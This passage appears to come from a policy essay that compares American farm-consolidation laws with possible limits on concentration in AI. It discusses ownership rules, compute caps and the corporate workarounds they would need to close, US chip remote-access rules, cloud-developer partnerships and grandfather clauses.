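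Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to slowing AI down to gain time to deal with its dangers, and they want more public control over the companies' decisions, but they treat these safety questions as separate from market power. The two are hard to separate, because their main reason for leaving the industry alone is that competition makes AI improve quickly. A reader who wants slower progress could take that as an argument for less competition.

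The conflict between spreading AI and keeping it safe is sharpest with open-weight models. They do more than any ownership rule could to spread AI beyond a few companies, but as Semafor notes, users can remove the guardrails that keep a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer can't take the model back after people have downloaded it, whereas a government that decided it had allowed too many data center owners could order some of them to sell, as North Dakota did with farmland.

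A government could also want dispersal at one stage and not at another. If twenty companies owned the data centers instead of five, frontier developers would depend less on any one owner, and the number of developers need not change. That would probably reduce private power without directly adding to the race, though cheaper or easier access to compute might tempt new developers to join. Officials could also find it harder to learn who is training a dangerous model, because they would have to ask twenty companies instead of five.

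## Which farm rules have an AI counterpart, and how would each be evaded?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of farm-consolidation laws with AI policy, so any match between the two is an inference. All four kinds of farm rule have a plausible AI version, and the ways farmers and packers got around the originals suggest how AI companies would respond:

| Farm rule | AI version | Likely evasion |
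|---|---|---|
| Corporations may not own farmland | Some kinds of investor may not own a frontier developer | Take a minority stake and sign an exclusive contract |
| One owner may irrigate only so many acres with subsidized water | One company may hold only so much compute | Rent from several cloud companies |
| Packers may not own hogs | Cloud and chip companies may not own frontier developers | Direct the developer by contract |
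| One person may collect only so much in crop subsidies | Public money, power and land stop above a set size | Split one project among many companies |

### Housing

The closest published comparison concerns houses. After the 2008 financial crisis, investment firms bought many single-family homes out of foreclosure, much as lenders had taken over farms in the 1930s. At least 25 firms invested a total of $60 billion, and the largest, Invitation Homes, owned about 82,500 houses at its peak. In *Saving the American Dream*, Reilly Knorr drafts a law that would stop corporations from owning or leasing single-family rental homes. The draft follows the farm laws but closes several of their gaps:

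- It covers indirect ownership and every kind of interest in a house, "legal, beneficial, or otherwise."
- Knorr suggests that it also cover management contracts, which let a company run homes that individuals own on paper.
- It has no grandfather clause. Companies would have three years to sell the homes they already owned.
- Tenants could sue to enforce it, as well as the attorney general and local prosecutors.

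Few legislatures have gone nearly that far. Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in 22 states introduced 34 bills on investor-owned homes, according to CSG East's *Fewer corporate landlords in states with strong tenant protections, finds new report*. Only one had become law at the time of the count, a New York measure that makes large investors wait 90 days before buying a one- or two-family home. In January 2026, President Trump said he would move to ban institutional investors from buying single-family homes. RealAgriculture's *What happens to farm balance sheets if investors can't own farmland* (2026) considered what a similar ban would mean for farmers.

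Buyers and renters may have opposite interests in such a law. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Battle Over Institutional Landlords* (2026) describes the economist Coven's model of large landlords entering a local market. Where the landlords bought the most homes, they accounted for about 20 percent of the rise in home prices, but they probably lowered rents by adding to the supply of rental homes. Most smaller AI developers rent their compute. If a law pushed the largest companies out of the data-center business, data centers might become cheaper to buy, but chips could become more expensive to rent.

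### Who may own a frontier developer

An AI version of a corporate-farming law would bar certain kinds of owner from holding a frontier developer of any size. It might exclude foreign companies, investment funds or the largest technology companies. US officials can already block a foreign purchase on national-security grounds or challenge a merger that would reduce competition, but they judge these deals one at a time. No US law appears to bar a whole class of owners from holding a frontier developer.

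Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Kevin Frazier suggest that regulators presume against any acquisition by a dominant AI company, such as one of the largest buyers of compute. The buyer would have to show that the deal would not hurt consumers, whereas today the government has to prove that it would. They also suggest approving some deals on the condition that the buyer later sell what it bought if, for example, a few firms come to hold most of the world's compute. They offer these ideas to start a debate and do not endorse all of them.

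The main evidence cited for a rule on acquisitions comes from the drug industry, where companies sometimes buy a small rival and then abandon its product. One study found that a drug project was 23.4 percent less likely to continue if its buyer already sold an overlapping drug. No comparable figure exists for AI. The largest technology companies also gained much of their influence over OpenAI and Anthropic by investing in them, and a rule on acquisitions would not have covered those investments.

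The UK's competition authority examined one of those investments and found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI through billions of dollars of funding, informal access to OpenAI's management, its role as exclusive supplier of compute and an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology. But the authority concluded that this fell short of control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. A law that barred Microsoft from controlling a frontier developer would therefore have allowed the arrangement.

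A lower limit on each investor's stake would help, but even with a 25 percent limit, four technology companies could together own all of a developer. Nebraska's Initiative 300 avoided this problem by requiring relatives to hold a majority of the votes, which limited everyone else's combined share. An AI law could likewise limit the combined stake of all large technology companies, and treat exclusive supply contracts and licenses as signs of control.

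Even a well-drafted ownership rule would not limit the size of frontier developers, just as Nebraska's rule did not limit the size of feedlots. A ban on control by cloud companies, for example, would not have made OpenAI smaller.

### A cap on compute

No country appears to limit the total compute that one company may own or use. Suppose a legislature set a cap of 1 gigawatt, measured by the electricity that a company's AI chips and their supporting equipment can draw. A developer owns data centers with a capacity of 0.9 gigawatts and leases another 0.8 gigawatts from each of three cloud companies. It uses

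0.9 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.3 gigawatts

Whether it breaks the law depends on the attribution rule:

| What counts toward the developer's cap | Gigawatts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute it owns | 0.9 | Within the cap |
| Compute that it and its subsidiaries own | 0.9 | Within the cap |
| Compute from each supplier, counted separately | 0.9 at most | Within the cap |
| All compute it owns or leases | 3.3 | 2.3 over the cap |

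The first attribution rule resembles the old 160-acre limit, which ignored leased land. The third resembles the Bureau of Reclamation's practice of applying that limit separately in each irrigation district. Under either rule, all four companies in the example could comply while one of them, the developer, used all the compute. Only the last rule, which counts leases, would put the developer over the cap.

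The developer could reduce its count under the ownership test to zero by selling the data centers it owns to investors and leasing them back. Iowa's farm law allows a similar arrangement. According to CSG Midwest, some trusts there may own up to 1,500 acres, and more if they lease the land to its previous owner.

Counting leases would not be enough if the developer could divide itself. Four companies with 0.825 gigawatts each would all be within the cap, so the law would have to add up the compute of companies under common control. The developer might then pay an unrelated company to train models to its specifications on that company's own chips, much as packers pay growers to raise hogs. To cover this, the rule would also have to count compute that others use on the developer's behalf. The full attribution rule would be

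compute counted = owned and used + leased + used by others on its behalf

added up across every company under common control.

This rule limits only the use of compute, so a cloud company that rented out all its chips would count as using none and could own any number of them. A legislature that also worried about dependence on a few cloud companies would need a second cap, on ownership.

The cap also has to specify the period over which use is measured. A developer that used 3.3 gigawatts for 110 days and nothing for the rest of the year would average just under 1 gigawatt. A limit on the annual average would therefore allow one very large training run each year, unless the law also capped peak use.

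Enforcing the cap would require a central record of leases. Each of the three cloud companies knows that it leases the developer 0.8 gigawatts, but none can see the other two leases. Saskatchewan has no central record of farmland leases, which makes it harder for the province to find illegal foreign control. For compute, regulators could require every cloud company to report its large customers and their parent companies. A few companies rent out most of the world's AI chips, so this would take far fewer reports than tracking farm leases.

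### The US rule on renting chips

The United States has already tried to close a leasing gap, though for national security and not to limit concentration. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gained access to the chips at a data center in Norway belonging to the British company Nscale. Nscale's customer was Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

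Officials first dealt with subsidiaries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license to receive advanced chips wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance covered chip exports to such companies but did not settle what happened when someone else bought the chips and rented them out.

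A new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere in the world, that the supplier knows will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Several of its provisions deal with problems that also arose under the farm caps:

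- It looks to the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent company, so a subsidiary in Singapore does not hide a Chinese owner.
- It covers compute provided "to or for" these companies, which could include work that someone else does on their behalf.
- It adds up the capacity of "linked data centers," meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. GAO had recommended a similar test for landholdings that someone ran as a single farm.
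- It applies if a data center takes on such a customer later, even if it bought its chips for another purpose.
- It gives data centers that already serve these customers 90 days to get a license, instead of exempting them permanently.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance." A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A B200 scores about 36,000, so ByteDance's 2,000 would total 72 million, six times the threshold.

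That may not end the arrangement, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for social media users, and ByteDance runs some of the world's largest. The same chips can also train a language model, so officials would have to find out what a customer uses the chips for, which is much harder than counting them.

The threshold leaves another possible gap because it applies to each data center or linked group, not to each customer. A company could rent 750 H100s in each of eleven unlinked data centers, 8,250 in all, and every site would stay below the threshold. Farm owners used the same kind of gap when they spread their land across irrigation districts. The gap matters less for training, which is difficult to spread across unlinked sites, but a company could use the scattered chips to run models it had already trained.

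The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about earlier rentals open to dispute. The public can comment until January 2027.

### Separating cloud and chip companies from developers

The closest AI counterparts to a ban on meatpackers owning hogs come from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that regulators could keep AI model developers out of related markets, stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, and stop the big technology companies from owning data centers and energy companies.

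Google would be the hardest case, since it designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models within one corporate group. The government would have to split it up, which it could do by giving Alphabet's shareholders stock in a new, separate AI developer. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes, so they would control both companies if the new one had the same classes of stock. A California landowner once did something similar, putting its excess acres into 26 corporations and giving the shares to its own stockholders. An effective order would also have to bar anyone from controlling both companies.

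Microsoft and Amazon rely more on investments and contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, used its power to demand documents from companies to study three such partnerships. FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the publicly reported investments as $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies received much more than shares:

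- They got rights to part of the developers' revenue, and could still end up buying the developers outright.
- Some got exclusive or preferential treatment, rights to be consulted, or the possibility of influence through board seats.
- They got access to some of the developers' intellectual property, financial data and information on how models performed, although they were building competing models themselves.
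- The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

The FTC calls the last term "circular spending." In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $8 billion in a developer, which must spend $6 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If those services cost $4 billion to provide, the investor has spent a net $6 billion (8 − 6 + 4) for shares worth $8 billion. It has also gained a large customer that may find it hard to leave.

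These terms resemble a hog production contract because they give the supplier influence over how the other company works and make it costly to switch. But the cloud company pays for the data center, whereas a hog grower pays for the barn. Developers also have more choices than most growers. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to rent $11.6 billion of capacity from Akamai, according to DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*.

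The FTC staff based their findings mainly on documents from before September 2024 and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They also warned that the findings might not apply to other partnerships.

A cloud company could evade a ban on owning shares in developers by offering them cheap compute in return for exclusivity and a share of revenue. Iowa faced this problem with meatpackers and barred them from financing hog farms as well as owning them. A ban on all contracts between cloud companies and developers would go too far, since most developers could not train models without rented compute. The law would instead have to forbid particular terms, and the FTC's findings suggest some candidates: exclusivity, board seats, required spending and access to a competitor's technical secrets.

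Legislators could also regulate conduct without forcing companies to separate their businesses. The law review article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines three practices that could keep rivals out: refusing to supply them, requiring exclusive deals, and selling one product only to customers who take another. It also proposes antitrust reforms to keep the AI market competitive. Iowa's settlement with Smithfield regulated conduct by requiring the company to buy at least a quarter of its hogs on the open market for two years. A similar rule could require a cloud company to offer a minimum share of its chips to developers in which it has no stake, on the same terms its partners get.

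Separation could also hurt developers that want to become less dependent on cloud companies. If the law kept model developers out of related markets, as AI Now suggests, and counted data centers among those markets, OpenAI and Anthropic could not build their own and would have to keep renting. Ranchers who build a slaughterhouse run into the same problem under a packer ban. A narrower law could let developers own compute for their own use but not rent it to competitors.

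### Conditions on public money, power and land

Governments help data centers with tax breaks, land and connections to the electricity grid, and they could withhold that help from the largest projects. South Korea is considering a rule of this kind. A draft decree would let AI data centers outside Seoul skip a review of their effect on the grid if they contracted for 50 megawatts or less (Sean, 2026, *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres*). Larger sites, such as the conglomerate SK's campus at Ulsan, would still have to wait for the review.

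A company that wanted 1 gigawatt could apply for twenty sites of 50 megawatts. Farm partnerships used the same method when they added members to collect more subsidies. The decree could prevent it by adding up the capacity of sites that share an owner, a main customer or a network, as the US chip rule does with linked data centers.

Tax breaks would be even easier to multiply. Suppose a state charges 6 percent sales tax but exempts the first $1 billion of data-center equipment that each company buys. A developer buying $30 billion of equipment through one company would save $60 million, but it could save $1.8 billion by splitting the purchase evenly among thirty companies. Data-center owners often set up a separate company for each site anyway, to make borrowing easier. To prevent this, the state would have to apply the limit to the ultimate parent, as USDA does when it traces subsidies through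 companies to the people who own them.

A limit on tax breaks might still have little effect on size. In this example, the full exemption is worth 6 percent of the cost of the equipment, and a developer in a hurry might gladly give that up. Most western farms above 960 acres apparently paid the higher price for water and stayed large. Access to the grid gives governments more leverage because a data center can't run without electricity, but a company can avoid conditions on grid access by building its own generators.

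A government can set terms for data centers on public land without passing a general law. US agencies are considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, including 17 campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. The government could write an ownership limit or a compute cap into each lease, much as it made landowners sign contracts to sell excess acres before they got water from federal irrigation projects. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, so the limits would work best where the public site had something scarce, such as a ready grid connection.

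### Laws that add duties and laws that ban

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also impose duties based on size, but neither limits how large a developer can grow. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

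The Packers and Stockyards Act is the farm law closest to safety duties on large AI developers. It imposed duties on meatpackers but did not stop them from growing. Such duties may even favor large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. The duties could still make large AI developers safer, which is their main purpose.

SB 53's attribution rules could be useful in a cap. The law adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer can't get under the $500 million threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary. It also counts the compute used to modify a model after the first training run, so dividing one large run into several smaller ones doesn't reduce the total.

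The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The ban would apply to start-ups as well as Google, so a company could not comply by dividing itself or leasing its chips. Developers would have more reason to argue that their systems lack the listed traits. The ban also would not address concentration in the AI that remained legal, so the same few companies could own most of the compute and sell most of the permitted products.

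### Moving abroad

Critics of Minnesota's corporate-farming law argued that it drove livestock to other states. In the twenty years after the law passed in 1973, Minnesota reportedly lost half its share of beef production and nearly all its share of beef packing. Those figures don't show that the law was responsible, because they aren't compared with figures from similar states.

Knorr argues in *Saving the American Dream* that a housing law would avoid the problem. A company can raise its cattle in another state, but it can't move its houses there. Compute resembles both. A finished data center stays where it is, but the company can build the next one elsewhere, and a developer can rent chips in Norway without relocating. If the 1-gigawatt cap counted only compute in the United States, the developer in the example could comply by moving its three leases abroad.

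Companies can also reincorporate in another state. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, reports that Delaware changed its company law after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to reincorporate their companies elsewhere. A state that capped compute only for companies incorporated there would face similar threats.

Two existing laws avoid both problems. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a developer can escape only by giving up its European customers. The US chip rule applies to American technology in any country. A compute cap could likewise cover every developer that sells in the United States and count its compute worldwide. A small state would have less power to do this, since a developer might give up that state's customers rather than comply. Even the United States would have less influence over a foreign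 developer that had few American customers and used Chinese chips.

### Exemptions for existing companies

Companies that already own a lot of compute would probably ask for a grandfather clause, as corporate farms did. Missouri's clause also let corporations expand the land they held in 1975 by up to 20 percent over five years.

If a 1-gigawatt cap exempted existing data centers, the five companies that own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute could keep all of it, while no newcomer could grow large enough to challenge them. This effect would fade if the exemption covered only the chips, which become outdated within a few years. If it covered the site, the owner could keep installing better chips. If chips did 40 percent more work per watt each year, a site with the same power supply could do about 5.4 times as much computing after five years (1.4⁵). Nebraska's exempt feedlots also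 had room to add cattle on land they already owned.

Limits on new construction have much the same effect as a grandfather clause. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, voted to pause new applications. A month later a state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. There may be good reasons for these pauses, such as the strain on the grid, but they also protect the owners of existing data centers from new competitors.

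A deadline for selling or giving up leases would be fairer to newcomers. North Dakota gave corporations ten years in 1932, and Knorr's housing draft allows three. Ten years would be far too long for AI because the chips would be obsolete before their owner had to sell them. The 90 days in the US chip rule may be enough to end a lease but not to sell a data center at a reasonable price.

### Limits that go out of date

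Congress set the 160-acre limit in 1902 and didn't raise it to 960 acres until 1982. A fixed limit on compute would go out of date much faster. Suppose that 1 gigawatt of data centers holds 10 percent of all AI compute when a cap takes effect, that chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year, and that total compute doubles every year. The table shows the largest share of the total that one company could then hold under three kinds of cap:

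| Years after the law | Cap of 1 gigawatt | Cap on the amount of compute | Cap of 10 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 10% |

Both fixed caps soon become much stricter than the legislature intended. Companies would press for exemptions, and officials might stop enforcing the law, as they did with parts of the 160-acre rule. A gigawatt cap would also be a poor limit on how capable a model one company could train, because a gigawatt would support 5.4 times as much computing after five years.

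Thresholds that trigger legal duties go out of date for a different reason, which is that better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, well below SB 53's threshold. California therefore requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament.

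A cap set as a share of a total adjusts automatically as the total changes. The United States already uses one for exports. Under a January 2026 rule described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a company that wants to sell certain Nvidia chips to China must show that the chips' total processing performance will not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, so the limit rises in proportion to American sales.

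A share cap, however, needs reliable figures for every large company, and public estimates are too imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind was using between 1.01 million and 2.55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 6 to 16 percent of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. A regulator relying on such estimates could not tell whether Google was complying with a 10 percent cap, so the law would have to make companies report the compute they own and rent.
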